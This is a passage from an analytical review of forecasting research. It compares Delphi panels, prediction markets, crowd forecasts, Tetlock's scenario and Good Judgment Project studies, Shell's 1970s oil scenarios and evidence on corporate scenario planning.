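The differences between the four methods were not statistically significant overall. On individual questions, Delphi beat the meetings twice and the meetings beat the prediction markets three times, with no results in the opposite direction. Eight specialists Graefe and Armstrong consulted beforehand had not expected meetings to beat any of the other three methods.

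All three structured methods easily beat the typical member. Only Delphi clearly beat the plain average, and Graefe and Armstrong call the gains modest. They also used a one-tailed test, which can detect only improvement and so makes it easier to find.

Another problem with this comparison is that the plain average was the mean of the first estimates, while the Delphi answer was the median of the second ones. One extreme guess can shift a mean a lot but barely affects a median, so part of Delphi's gain may come from using the median. This can't explain the whole gain, because the nominal groups also used a median and gained less. Comparing the Delphi answer with the median of the first estimates would show how much the feedback contributed.

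The students' opinions of the methods did not closely match the methods' accuracy. They liked the nominal groups best and the prediction markets least. Delphi participants reported the most disagreement with their group and the most confidence in its answers, while people who had met face to face were the least confident.

Graefe and Armstrong chose questions on which nobody was likely to have special knowledge, and the groups had no boss to defer to. They expect structured methods to outperform meetings by more when members know different things and some outrank others, as in most organisations. That seems likely, but their experiment didn't test it. The experiment also didn't test foresight, because the answers were already in reference books.

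For his doctoral thesis, *Prediction Markets versus Alternative Methods*, Graefe (2009) ran a field experiment comparing the methods on questions about the future. Students and experts traded on statements from an existing Delphi survey in a prediction market called TechForX. Graefe concluded that the market did as well as the survey on long-term questions, but he based this on how closely the market's results correlated with the survey's. That correlation is no evidence that either method was accurate, though an organisation might take it as a reason to use whichever is cheaper.

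The thesis also tested whether people follow a group's advice. In the laboratory, participants overrode the prediction markets' answers more often than those of the other three methods, and their own answers were less accurate as a result. A method that people find hard to understand may therefore help less than its accuracy suggests.

### China's lithography machines

RAND's *How to Forecast China's Lithography Leap* (May 2026) compares how well a Delphi exercise and crowdsourced forecasting could predict China's progress in making its own lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon wafers. US export controls restrict China's access to the best of these machines.

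The crowd forecast the answers to two questions on a RAND website between 22 October and 30 November 2024. The first, *Will a Chinese organization produce DUV (ArFi) photolithography machines* (2024), was whether, before 1 January 2026, a Chinese organisation would produce an immersion deep-ultraviolet machine that could process at least 140 wafers an hour. These machines are an older type that chipmakers still need. The second, *Will a Chinese organization produce EUV photolithography machines* (2024), was whether, before 1 January 2030, a Chinese organisation would produce an extreme-ultraviolet machine that could process at least 90 wafers an hour. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines commercially. Both thresholds were about half the speed of ASML's latest models, and prototypes did not count.

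The crowd's final forecasts were 37% for the first question and 45% for the second. Ying Yi Dang, a RAND technology fellow who helped develop the questions, told the RAND Forecasting Initiative at the time that her team would compare the crowd's forecasts with those of RAND analysts. This strengthens the study, because nobody could have chosen the questions to suit a known result.

China seems to have missed the first deadline by several months. The Straits Times (2026), in *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools*, reported in July that mass production had begun and that deliveries were planned for the same year. *China begins mass production of homegrown immersion chipmaking machines in major breakthrough* (James, 2026) gave figures of about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. If the answer was no, the crowd's 37% forecast has a Brier score of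 2 × 0.37² = 0.27, compared with 0.5 for a forecast of 50%.

According to a summary of the study by ThinkTankWeekly, the Delphi group was slightly more accurate. But we can't conclude much from one question with a known answer. When the answer is no, the group that gave the lower probability scores better, whether it reasoned well or was just pessimistic. If the deadline had been a year later and the new machines had met the speed requirement, the more optimistic group would have scored better.

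The crowd's record shows how unstable such a ranking can be. *Forecasted Questions* (2024), an early November page from the site, gives the crowd's consensus on the first question as 25%, which would have earned a penalty of 0.125. By the end of the month, that penalty had more than doubled. The crowd's members also knew they would not be scored, so they had less reason to take care than people in an ordinary tournament. Because the two groups were made up of different people, a difference between them could come from who took part as easily as from the method.

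The second question has no answer yet, but an analyst can make a rival forecast with a simple procedure. AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* estimates that China's 2025 prototype was about as advanced as ASML's demonstration machines of 2006 or 2008. The chipmaker TSMC first used ASML's machines to make 5-nanometre chips commercially in 2020, 14 or 12 years later. With the same delay, China would reach that stage between 2037 and 2039.

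This resembles the structured analogies that Green and Armstrong tested, but uses only one analogy. It makes 45% by 2030 look much too high, although the crowd was predicting a machine capable of a certain speed, while the AI Futures Project was predicting large-scale commercial use. The project also lists reasons why China might go faster than ASML, such as knowing which designs worked, and warns that RAND's crowd forecasts are sensitive to wording.

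### Developments missing from the questionnaire

All these comparisons used questions written in advance. The first round of a Delphi can also ask panellists to name developments themselves, which produces many separate lists without anyone having to meet.

Sackman reprints the 25 items on progress in automation from the Delphi questionnaire in Gordon and Helmer's 1964 RAND study. Several describe things that are now ordinary, including direct links between shops and banks to check credit, automated searches for legal information, and computers in tax collection. "Remote facsimile newspapers and magazines printed at home" was nearly right, since people now receive news electronically at home, but most read it on a screen. Others have not happened, such as a universal language that evolves from automated communication.

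The list has no item for personal computers, email or computer hacking, which are large omissions from a list about automation. It does include a darker use of the technology, "centralized (possibly random) wire tapping." Many entries describe an institution, such as a library, a tax office or a school, doing its existing work by machine. The panelists apparently found it harder to imagine what people would do with computers of their own.

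This check is informal and open to hindsight bias, because it was made knowing what happened later. The study also covered general scientific advances, and some of the missing ideas could have appeared there. We would need a list drawn up by one well-read person in 1964 to say whether the panel added anything, and we don't have one. Sackman's students don't provide that comparison, because they only put the panel's events in order and didn't have to think of any themselves.

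Japan's government has run national Delphi surveys of future technology since the early 1970s, and evaluators can count how many of the listed topics came about. A high count would show that the panels picked realistic topics, but it would not reveal developments they missed. Evaluators can find those only by looking in the old surveys for each item in a separate record of what happened.

The usual way of reporting a Delphi may also discard the answers most useful for anticipating surprises. The chart from the 1964 study gives the median date for each event and the range of the middle half of the panel. If one expert in ten had a good reason to predict a date decades earlier than everyone else's, the chart would not show it, and an event on the list could still come as a surprise.

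In his study of home communications, Bedford found the panellists' written comments more useful than their numbers. He therefore stopped aiming for consensus and designed a procedure in which teams with contrasting views responded to each other's arguments. This procedure doesn't produce the single figure that makes a Delphi easy to compare with a crowd forecast, but it keeps minority opinions visible.

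## Scenario thinking and teamwork in Tetlock's forecasting studies

In a scenario workshop, people imagine possible futures together. The psychologist Philip Tetlock has studied how scenario thinking and teamwork each affect accuracy. In one study, he had political experts work through detailed stories about the break-up of Canada. Their probabilities stopped adding up to 100% and apparently became less accurate. In a later study, Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and their colleagues taught some forecasters to think in scenarios and put some in teams. Both the training and the teamwork improved forecasts.

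### Splitting Canada into stories

The Canadian exercise comes from Tetlock's book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), which is best known for showing how poorly experts predict. Collins explains in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment* that, over almost 20 years, Tetlock asked experts to rate the chances of three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election. The experts typically had a doctorate and averaged 12 years in their field. Their forecasts were barely more accurate than giving each outcome a one-in-three chance, and less accurate than simple formulas that assumed the recent past would continue.

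In the book's first chapter, *Quantifying the Unquantifiable*, Tetlock borrows two labels for experts from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Foxes "know many little things" and draw on several traditions, while hedgehogs "know one big thing" and apply it everywhere. Foxes were more accurate, so an exercise that pushed hedgehogs to consider more possibilities looked like a promising way to improve their forecasts.

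Consultants were already selling scenario exercises as a cure for overconfidence. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib (2006), reports that Tetlock tried the technique on his experts with two subjects, the possible breakup of Canada and the Japanese economy. For Canada, the experts had to give probabilities to many combinations of events: whether separatists won elections, how a referendum went, whether the economy slumped and how bitter the dispute became. These probabilities should have added up to 1, and they did when Tetlock asked only the simple question. According to Collins, after Tetlock split the question into branches, the total averaged 1.58, and 2.09 among the foxes.

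For example, a hypothetical expert might first give Canada a 10% chance of breaking up. She then reads six stories in which the country breaks up and five in which it survives. To be consistent, she would have to give the break-up stories less than 2% each on average. But in one of them, Quebec leaves, the Maritime provinces stay with Ontario, and Alberta considers joining the United States. She pictures this so clearly that 2% feels too low, and she gives each break-up story 8%.

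| | One simple question | Separate stories | Scaled back to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada breaks up | 10% | 6 stories × 8% = 48% | 30% |
| Canada holds together | 90% | 5 stories × 22% = 110% | 70% |
| **Total** | 100% | 158% | 100% |

None of her answers looks silly on its own. Her mistake is to ask whether each story could happen without keeping track of how much probability she has already assigned to the others. In a passage that Caplan quotes, Tetlock attributes this mistake to the vividness of the images and the effort of keeping all the other possibilities in mind.

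Even after her probabilities are scaled back to total 100%, the chance of a break-up is 30%, three times her original answer, because the total for the break-up scenarios grew almost fivefold and the total for the survival scenarios grew by only about a fifth. If Canada holds together, her Brier score worsens from 0.02 to 0.18.

The real experts seem to have been affected similarly. In a chapter-by-chapter summary of *Expert Political Judgment*, LeCompte reports that imagining a scenario raised its perceived likelihood more when it involved change than when things stayed the same. The effect was also stronger for specialists than for people outside their own field. When they learned that their numbers didn't add up, hedgehogs tended to return to their original forecasts, while foxes moved towards the proportions from the exercise. Collins says this lowered the foxes' accuracy to the hedgehogs'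 level.

The inflated totals are the more secure finding, because a set of probabilities that adds up to 2.09 is wrong whatever happens. LeCompte describes the evidence of lost accuracy as limited. The Canadian case is also an awkward test, since Quebec voted against independence in 1995 by only about one percentage point. An expert who had raised the chance of a break-up from 10% to 30% would have scored worse, but it's hard to be sure 10% was the better judgement.

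In the *Fault Trees* experiment, people gave too little weight to causes missing from a diagram, while Tetlock's experts gave too much to the possibilities in front of them. A scenario exercise might therefore keep people from overlooking a development but lead them to overrate it. That could suit an organisation that only wants a cheap contingency plan, but not one deciding how much insurance to buy. The exercise also did least for the people who most needed it, since it confused the foxes and left the hedgehogs about as closed-minded as before.

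Scenario exercises were more useful against hindsight bias. LeCompte reports that exercises about actual past conditions partly corrected experts' memories of their original forecasts. But when experts imagined alternative histories, their probabilities again added up to well over 100%.

Averaging the hedgehogs' forecasts worked better than trying to make them more open-minded. According to Collins, the average of their forecasts was more accurate than 95% of individual hedgehogs and about as accurate as the average of the foxes' forecasts, which beat only about 70% of individual foxes. Hedgehogs held very different ideologies, so their extreme mistakes partly cancelled out. In the conflicts Green studied, many people made the same mistake, and pooling forecasts helped much less.

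### Training and teams in the Good Judgment Project

The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and Mellers, was one of five university-based groups that competed in IARPA's tournament. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, describe the experiments that the project ran inside it. The first year began with 2,246 participants, all with at least a bachelor's degree. Apart from 653 who traded in prediction markets, the researchers assigned them at random to one of three kinds of training:

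- **No training.**
- **Scenario training.** Forecasters learned to generate new futures, consider more possibilities and use decision trees.
- **Probability training.** Forecasters learned to look for base rates, average estimates from polls, models and experts, and watch for biases such as overconfidence.

Each module took about 45 minutes. The researchers also varied how much contact forecasters had with others. Some worked alone, with or without access to the distribution of the crowd's forecasts. The rest joined teams of up to 25 people, who shared news, reasons and criticism on a website.

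Both kinds of training improved accuracy, and probability training improved it more. Team members did better than people who saw the crowd's forecasts, who did better than people working alone. The table gives average Brier scores for forecasts made in the first and last weeks of questions that were open for at least a month.

| First week → last week | No training | Scenario training | Probability training |
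|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0.44 → 0.31 | 0.41 → 0.29 | 0.40 → 0.29 |
| Alone, seeing the crowd's forecasts | 0.42 → 0.30 | 0.39 → 0.28 | 0.36 → 0.23 |
| In a team | 0.42 → 0.22 | 0.36 → 0.24 | 0.35 → 0.19 |

In the first week, untrained people working alone scored only a little better than 0.5, the score for always forecasting 50%. Scenario training lowered first-week scores by an average of 0.04 across the three rows, but its advantage was under 0.01 in the last week and even smaller in the middle two weeks. Probability training's average advantage was about 0.06 in the first week and still about 0.04 in the last. These raw averages are a little rough because forecasters chose which questions to answer, which the main analysis corrected for. Still, it makes sense that imagining more possibilities would help most before much news has come in.

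Teamwork followed the opposite pattern, with team members' advantage over people working alone doubling from 0.04 in the first week to 0.08 in the last. The growing gap fits better with members sharing news and prompting each other to take it into account than with teams helping mainly by thinking of more possibilities, which we'd expect to matter most at the start. People who wrote more comments also tended to be more accurate, but the correlation was weak (about 0.2).

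Seeing other people's forecasts can't explain the whole benefit of teamwork, because people who only saw the crowd's forecasts did worse than the teams. But discussion may not explain all of that difference, because team members also received extra training in how to explain their forecasts, criticise each other constructively and hold one another to high standards of evidence.

The scores also measure the accuracy of the average team member. Mellers and colleagues do not run the harder test for a group, which is to compare a team's forecast with a plain average of forecasts from the same number of people working alone. Their results show that joining a team makes a person a better forecaster. An organisation that already averages many separate forecasts would gain less from creating teams, but these experiments don't show how much less.

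### Superforecaster teams

At the end of the first year, the researchers put the 60 most accurate forecasters, five from each experimental condition, into five teams of 12. In the second year, these superforecasters beat every other group by a wide margin.

| Second-year group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Ordinary team, probability training | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
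| Superforecaster team | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Superforecasters were about as accurate in the first week of a question as untrained people working alone were in the last week. If their first-year success had been luck, they should have fallen back towards the average, but Mellers and colleagues found no sign of this. In *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues add that better forecasters knew more about politics and scored higher on intelligence tests.

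We can't tell from this design whether working in teams helped the 60 superforecasters, because the researchers didn't keep any of them working alone for comparison. The superforecasters also worked much harder than people in ordinary teams. They made an average of 7.8 predictions per question, compared with 1.6 in ordinary teams, and answered 95 questions, compared with 61. Being told that they were superforecasters may have motivated them, and so may having teammates who took the task just as seriously.

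Frequent updating matters because early confidence is often misplaced. Across the tournament, when forecasters gave an outcome a 100% chance, they were right only about 70% of the time in the first fifth of the period a question was open, compared with about 90% in the last fifth. Mellers and colleagues attributed the problem to forecasters who did not revise their forecasts.

### Why scenarios hurt the experts and helped the tournament forecasters

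The tournament's scenario training taught forecasters to avoid mistakes that Tetlock's experts had made: overpredicting change, building incoherent scenarios and giving mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities that add up to more than 1. In *Developing expert political judgment*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) list the steps of the training, in which forecasters first learned to make probabilities add up correctly and then to challenge assumptions, identify what was driving events and consider the best and worst cases.

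The tournament forecasters also had a different task from Tetlock's experts, who had to put a number on every branch of a large tree. The forecasters could use scenarios to think about a question, but they were scored only on their answer to it. For example, a forecaster could imagine several ways for the Italian prime minister Silvio Berlusconi to lose office by the end of the year and give a single probability that he would.

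This explanation is plausible, but neither study tested it directly. A direct test would give some people scenario training with the warnings and others the same training without them. The two studies also differed in their participants and questions, so the warnings may not explain the whole difference.

Chang and colleagues found that scenario and probability training worked equally well in the first year. Average scores were 0.42 without training and 0.38 with either kind. They analysed 384 people who had each answered more than 30 questions, a much smaller group than Mellers and colleagues used. Probability training's advantage over scenario training therefore depends partly on which forecasters are analysed. Neither effect was large, since on a yes-or-no question a score of 0.42 is equivalent to being off by 46 percentage points, and 0.38 to being off by 44.

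The researchers didn't repeat the comparison. In the second year, according to Chang and colleagues, they merged scenario and probability training into one module, and later versions added advice about politics. Trained forecasters beat untrained ones by 6% to 12% in all four years, a good result for less than an hour of training.

Results from the fourth year hint at which parts of the training mattered. The later training reminded forecasters to consider "wildcards, accidents, and black swans", meaning rare shocks, much as scenario planners recommend. When explaining a forecast, forecasters could tick a box to show which principles they had used. Those who ticked comparison classes, meaning they had looked at how often similar events happened, were significantly more accurate, while ticking wildcards made no significant difference.

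Thinking about wildcards may still be useful despite this result. Forecasters chose when to tick each box, and they may have thought about wildcards mainly on harder questions. A habit that helps on one question in a hundred would also barely affect an average score, even if that question mattered more than the rest put together.

### Comparisons with intelligence analysts

According to the publisher's description of Tetlock and Gardner's *Superforecasting*, superforecasters outperform even professional intelligence analysts who have access to classified data. This would be a remarkable result for amateurs using public information, but the description gives no scores to support it. The experiments by Mellers and colleagues don't test the claim, because they compare the project's recruits only with each other.

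In a class that Edge (2015) published, Tetlock said that IARPA had wanted the competing teams to beat the unweighted average of the crowd by 20% in the first year, rising to 50% in the fourth. The Good Judgment Project passed the fourth-year target in its first year. The other teams did not, and Tetlock thought they had been managed less well. He was describing his own team's victory, but the target was demanding.

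Even so, the win doesn't show how good individual forecasters were, because the project did more than average their answers. Its best algorithm gave some forecasters more weight than others, discounted old forecasts and "extremized" the result, moving it further from 50%. Suppose a group's average forecast is 70% on a set of questions where the answer turns out to be yes 85% of the time. The plain average would score 0.300. Moving the forecast to 85% would improve the score by 15%, to 0.255, even if no forecaster had learned anything.

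Any claim that superforecasters beat analysts calls for caution. If researchers compared a finely tuned combination of superforecasters' answers with a simple average of analysts' answers, some of the gap would come from the difference in method. A fair test would have both groups answer the same questions on the same days and combine their answers in the same way. It would also allow for differences in effort. Analysts with reports to write may not have time to revisit each question eight times, and a gap that arose for this reason would be little evidence about the value of classified information.

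There is better evidence that analysts could benefit from some of the same training. Chang and colleagues discuss the US intelligence estimates before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which stated with high confidence that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. By their count, about 13% of all countries and 17% of those in the Middle East had nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. They found no record that analysts had considered such a base rate. Iraq had used chemical weapons in the 1980s, so a sensible estimate would have been well above 17%, but starting from a low number might have led analysts to ask for stronger evidence.

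Chang and colleagues also say that their scenario training closely resembled what the intelligence community already taught its analysts. If so, the first-year experiment gives some support to that teaching, at least when it comes with warnings about probability.

### Questions written in advance

All this evidence comes from forecasters answering questions that other people had written. The tournament's questions covered matters that US intelligence agencies considered relevant to national security, such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a certain date. Forecasters could not score points for thinking of events that the questions didn't cover.

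The questions did include one of the tournament's biggest surprises. On 1 September 2011, the organisers asked whether a lethal confrontation involving government forces would take place in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The best forecasters began at around 20%, the base rate for a four-month period, and lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. On 11 December, a Chinese fisherman caught fishing illegally stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death with a piece of broken glass.

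Trained teams scored 1.44 on this question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone. These scores are equivalent to steady forecasts of about 15% and 19%. The teams were right to lower their forecasts over time, because a 20% chance of an incident over four months falls to about 5% with one month left if the risk is constant. Their worse score isn't good evidence that they reasoned badly, since events with a 20% chance do happen, and good forecasters score badly when they do.

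The questions also stayed open for only 102 days on average, with a range from 2 to 418, while scenario planners often look ten or twenty years ahead. The best forecast over three months is often that little will change, but the important developments over twenty years may be ones that no question-writer has thought of. This is one attraction of Scoblic and Tetlock's proposal to combine scenarios with probabilities.

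Tetlock's earlier research included much longer-range forecasts. In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) revisited predictions that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Tetlock and colleagues chose subjects that change slowly and have known causes, to give the forecasters a reasonable chance of being right.

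## Shell's oil scenarios and studies of scenario planning in companies

In October 1973, during a war between Israel and its neighbours, Arab oil producers cut output and stopped selling to some Western countries. By January the price of oil had roughly quadrupled, to nearly $12 a barrel. Planners at Royal Dutch/Shell had been warning their managers of an oil crisis for more than a year. Their success made scenario planning famous, partly because Pierre Wack, who had led the scenario team, wrote about it twelve years later. Former colleagues and historians have since given less flattering accounts.

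### What the planners wrote before the oil shock

Until the early 1970s, Shell planned six years ahead and assumed that existing trends would continue. Wack (1985), in *Scenarios*, says the company began to doubt this approach after a study of the year 2000 predicted that oil would switch from a buyers' market to a sellers' market, with sharp changes in price. Turnbull (2022), in *'No Solution to the Immediate Crisis'*, describes a similar early report in which the planner Ted Newland warned that producing countries might nationalise their oil. Shell's planners therefore seem to have had the main idea before they adopted scenario planning, which is usually credited with it.

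The table shows how their expectations developed. The prices come from Michael Jefferson's *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition* (2022). Jefferson joined Shell as chief economist in January 1974 and worked on the scenario team.

| Date | What the planners wrote |
|---|---|
| January 1971 | A "probabilistic" forecast with no oil price above $2.75 a barrel by 1975 or $3.50 by 1985 |
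| 1971 | Four scenarios. In one, producing governments tripled their tax on oil when a price agreement came up for renegotiation in 1975. |
| September 1972 to January 1973 | Six scenarios. Three had a break in oil supply, in 1975 by Wack's account and "before 1980" in the printed book. The highest price was $6.15. |
| May 1973 | A report urging governments to consider one scenario, in which oil threatened the prosperity of the industrialised world. Its authors called this "an extreme assumption". |

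Shell's planners foresaw an oil crisis but underestimated how severe it could be. Their highest price was about half the real one. They also expected the crisis to begin with a price negotiation rather than a war, and they dated it about two years too late.

Wack makes the stronger claim that by 1973 his team regarded a disruption as certain, and that only its date, its size and people's reactions were in doubt. He calls the scenarios from this stage "the Rapids", after the white water a canoeist hears around the bend. According to Jefferson, the name first appeared in a scenario book issued in October 1974, a year after the embargo. What the team wrote in May 1973 was more cautious than Wack's account, though the team may have been as sure as he remembered.

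### How they reached their conclusion

The planners worked out what each oil-producing country would want. Saudi Arabia had vast reserves but could not usefully spend the money it would earn by pumping as much as the West hoped to buy. Indonesia's large population needed the money, but the country lacked such reserves. No country had both vast reserves and a need for the money, so the planners expected producers to limit output and let the price rise. Wack writes that Shell's planners would have done the same in Iran's place.

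This resembles the "role thinking" that barely beat guessing in Green and Armstrong's experiments. It may have worked better here because the planners were asking which way large, stable interests would push events over several years, rather than trying to predict one decision at the end of a negotiation.

They also used a scenario to challenge the comfortable view that supply would keep up with demand. They listed everything that would have to happen for this to be true, and called the result the "three miracles" scenario. The first miracle was that explorers would find enough oil in every province at once. Shell's exploration staff gave each province a 30% chance of yielding what was needed. If there were three provinces and their chances were independent, the chance of success in all three would be 0.3³, or less than 3%. The second miracle was that producing countries would willingly deplete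 their reserves to meet their customers' needs. The third was that no war, accident or surge in demand would occur once spare capacity had gone.

Wack's team used detail to show managers how many things had to go right for business as usual to continue, whereas detail had led Tetlock's experts to overestimate how likely their stories were.

### What managers did with the scenarios

Shell's top management responded to the 1972 scenarios by extending the method to more of the company and warning the governments of oil-importing countries. But Wack estimates that no more than a third of Shell's important decision centres acted on the scenarios. Schoemaker and Phadnis (2025) say in *How to Make Scenario Planning Stick* that Shell ignored its first scenarios because a small group of planners in London produced them without involving enough senior leaders.

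The investment most clearly traced to the early scenarios went badly. Shell's planners reasoned that higher oil prices would help coal and nuclear power. According to Jefferson, this led Shell to buy half of Gulf General Atomics, which had a new nuclear reactor design, in 1973. Gulf bought Shell out in 1981, after Shell decided that it could not build the reactor profitably. Shell lost money even though its planners were right about oil, because their scenario did not cover whether a particular reactor would work commercially.

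Wack says the scenarios also led Shell to prepare for a much deeper recession than it would otherwise have expected. Jefferson remembers the company's economic estimates in January 1974 as too optimistic, and says the crisis affected growth and inflation more than Shell's operating companies had anticipated. Both statements could be true if the estimates would have been even more optimistic without the scenarios. Shell had a more specific success in 1981. Other oil companies stockpiled oil after war broke out between Iran and Iraq, but Shell sold its surplus before prices collapsed, according to the introduction to Wack's article.

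Fosbrook (2017), in *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies*, questions the link between scenarios and Shell's strategy or profits. She traces the legend of Shell's scenarios largely to business publishing. The journalist Art Kleiner wrote an admiring account of Wack in 1989 and then ghostwrote two influential books by former Shell planners. Turnbull welcomes her scepticism but found evidence in Wack's papers that the scenarios did influence the company. Two former Shell planners wrote in *Harvard Business Review* (2013) only that the team had envisioned the decade's crises "to some extent".

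### What other forecasters expected

Ordinary forecasts did badly in this period. Wack reprints a survey from early 1971 in which American executives expected inflation of nearly 4.5% a year in the 1970s and only mild recessions. Inflation averaged about 7%. The best-known American economic forecasters did not foresee the recession that began in late 1973.

But these people were forecasting the whole economy, and many had no special reason to study oil. A fairer comparison would be with other oil companies, and Turnbull notes that some of them also warned governments about coming shortages. Shell's planners may still have explained the danger better than their rivals did.

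One person working outside the team may have forecast the oil price better than it did. Jefferson says that before he joined Shell he told its British chairman to expect $10 to $12 a barrel after 1976, when the highest figure in Shell's own forecast was far lower. This would be remarkable unaided judgement, but he published this account about fifty years later. Many other people must have given the chairman their opinions about oil prices, and those who were wrong have no reason to report them.

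### Shell's later record

strategy+business, a magazine for executives, credits Shell's scenarios with alerting its directors to the 1973 crisis, the price shock of 1979, the price collapse of 1986 and the fall of the Soviet Union. Insiders remember several of these differently.

The 1979 oil shock followed the overthrow of the Shah of Iran. Jefferson says he had a hunch in March 1976 that the Shah would be overthrown, and that only one other member of the scenario team took it seriously. In June 1978 the team's scenario book mentioned a coup in Saudi Arabia or Iran as a possible "accident". Jefferson also says that Wack and Newland were incorrigible optimists who did not prepare soon enough for the later fall in prices. By November 1979 Jefferson had moved to Shell's European organisation, which that month issued a scenario called "Hard Times" in which prices rose steeply and then fell.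 As for the Soviet collapse, Schoemaker and Phadnis list Shell among the many organisations that failed to anticipate the fall of the Berlin Wall.

Jefferson is defending his own record, and he may remember his colleagues' mistakes better than his own. But his story about Iran, if accurate, shows how a scenario team can lose a member's idea. Collecting each member's list separately would at least have recorded it.

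The scenario books also contain good and bad calls about energy technology. In January 1977 the planners perceptively wrote that the cost of solar panels could fall by 90% between 1985 and 2000, and that solar power would not have a major impact until the first decades of the 21st century. A year earlier they had expected nuclear power to approach half of electricity generation by 1990, although they included a "nuclear disappointment" case. Nuclear power has never supplied 20% of the world's electricity. Selective quotation can therefore make Shell look brilliant or foolish. Jefferson describes more than a dozen of the books, but he does not count how many of the developments they described occurred.

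### How scenarios change experts' judgements

Shell's history cannot show what its managers would have thought without scenarios. Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, came closer to answering this by questioning experts before, during and after three workshops. American transport agencies held the workshops to help them decide what to build over the next 30 years, and invited company executives, government planners and others who knew the subject. The first two workshops worked like this:

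1. A few days beforehand, each expert said whether the agency should make each of 15 or 16 investments, such as a road or a port, and how confident they were in that advice.
2. The researchers assigned each expert at random to one of several scenarios, balancing the groups by type of employer. The experts read their scenario before they arrived.
3. In the morning, the experts with the same scenario discussed it together. Each of them then divided 100 points among the investments, vetoed up to three as wasteful, and answered the original questions again.
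4. After lunch everyone heard about all the scenarios and how the investments had fared in each. The experts then answered the questions for a third time.

The experts' overall confidence hardly changed. In the first workshop, at a state transport department, they were "highly certain" of 46% of their judgements both before the exercise and after considering all the scenarios. In the second, at a seaport, their confidence averaged 81.1% before and 81.4% after.

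Individual experts did change their answers, on 55% of questions at the state department and 69% at the port. Experts at the state department also became more sceptical, opposing 20% of the investments before the workshop and 27% after it. But there was no control group. People who answer the same questions twice often give slightly different answers, particularly on a seven-point scale like the one used at the port, so some of these changes would probably have happened without a workshop.

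In the morning session, working through a single scenario tended to shift experts' advice towards their group's judgement. When a group at the port had judged an investment useful in its scenario, 63% of the changes in its members' advice favoured that investment, compared with 31% when the group had judged it wasteful. Experts who had been completely certain of their advice changed it about half as often as experts in general.

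This is slightly worrying because the researchers had picked each expert's scenario at random, so receiving it was no evidence that it would come true. Spending a morning on one possible future still seems to have affected the experts' real-world advice about what to build, perhaps through a milder form of the inflated probabilities that Tetlock found. A more favourable explanation is that the discussion gave experts new reasons that would apply in many futures. Some connection between the votes and the advice was also almost bound to appear, because the same people supplied both.

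At the third workshop, 27 experts chose how firmly a federal agency should commit to each of 13 types of infrastructure. The least flexible option was to build specific projects, and the most flexible was to set money aside for that type of infrastructure. The experts chose the least flexible option 65% of the time before considering several scenarios and 50% of the time afterward.

That change is useful if the future really is uncertain, and it does not require anyone to predict what will happen. But the evidence for it may be weaker than it looks. The statistical test treated all 351 choices as independent, although each person made 13 of them. The questionnaire also identified the more flexible options, and after a day of hearing about uncertainty, participants could guess which answer the organisers wanted.

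### Confidence, ranges and framing

Phadnis and colleagues found only three earlier experiments on whether scenarios affect managers' judgement, all of them with students. Two measured confidence and got opposite results:

- Schoemaker (1993) asked MBA students for ranges around their forecasts of things like profit margins and market share. The ranges became wider after the students had used scenarios, but he had no control group.
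- Kuhn and Sniezek (1996) asked psychology undergraduates for forecasts five decades ahead, such as the murder rate in Chicago. Those who had read one or more scenarios were more confident than a control group.

The students in the first experiment knew more about their subject, which may explain the difference. Someone who knows an industry can use a scenario to find gaps in a forecast, while someone who knows nothing about future murder rates may just welcome a story. But the transport experts also knew their subject well, and their confidence did not change.

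None of these experiments shows whether people became more accurate. Wider ranges are an improvement only if the old ones missed the actual outcome too often. Shell's planners would have benefited from a wider range in January 1973, when their worst case for the oil price was $6.15. But a forecast that oil will cost between $1 and $100 is too wide to be useful, even though it is almost certain to be right.

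In the third experiment, Meissner and Wulf (2013) found that scenarios reduced framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same options are described in different words. Their students also rated their own decisions as better, but these ratings are less convincing than the first result because people tend to think well of decisions they have worked hard on.

### Do companies that use scenarios perform better?

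Phelps, Chan and Kapsalis (2001) looked for a connection between scenario planning and business results. Phadnis and colleagues report that companies that used scenario planning more grew faster and had higher profits and returns on capital. But successful companies can afford planning departments, so profits may lead to scenario planning rather than result from it.

The study was also very small. Goodwin and Wright report that only 22 water companies and 25 information technology consultancies returned the questionnaire, and they refuse to draw even tentative conclusions. In a sample of 22, a correlation has to be larger than about 0.42 to be statistically significant. A study this small would therefore miss a modest benefit, and would probably overestimate any significant benefit it found.

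Measuring companies' foresight several years before their profits would show which came first, but good management could still explain both, because a well-run company is likely to still be well run seven years later, whatever its planners do. A convincing study would have to compare companies that started with similar profits, growth and management, or assign scenario planning at random.

Individual examples prove little. By 1981, 38% of the 1,000 largest American companies said they used scenario planning, so some were bound to do well. Fosbrook notes that General Electric tried scenarios in 1967, before Shell's became famous, and lost a large part of its market share in the 1980s.

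### Goodwin and Wright on rare events

Goodwin and Wright argue that companies that doubt scenarios will not solve the problem of rare events with large effects by switching to forecasts, because every method has some weakness that matters most for such events.

| Method | What it does well | Why it may fail on a rare event |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical forecasting | Uses large amounts of data consistently | The data contain few extreme cases or none |
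| Expert judgement | Can be used when data are scarce | Experts get too little feedback to learn from their mistakes |
| Delphi panel | Lets people challenge each other's reasons | Most panels exchange only numbers |
| Prediction market | Responds quickly to news | Traders do not share reasons and may all believe the same theory |
| Scenario planning | Traces how causes might combine in new ways | People may repeat current worries or put too much faith in a detailed story |

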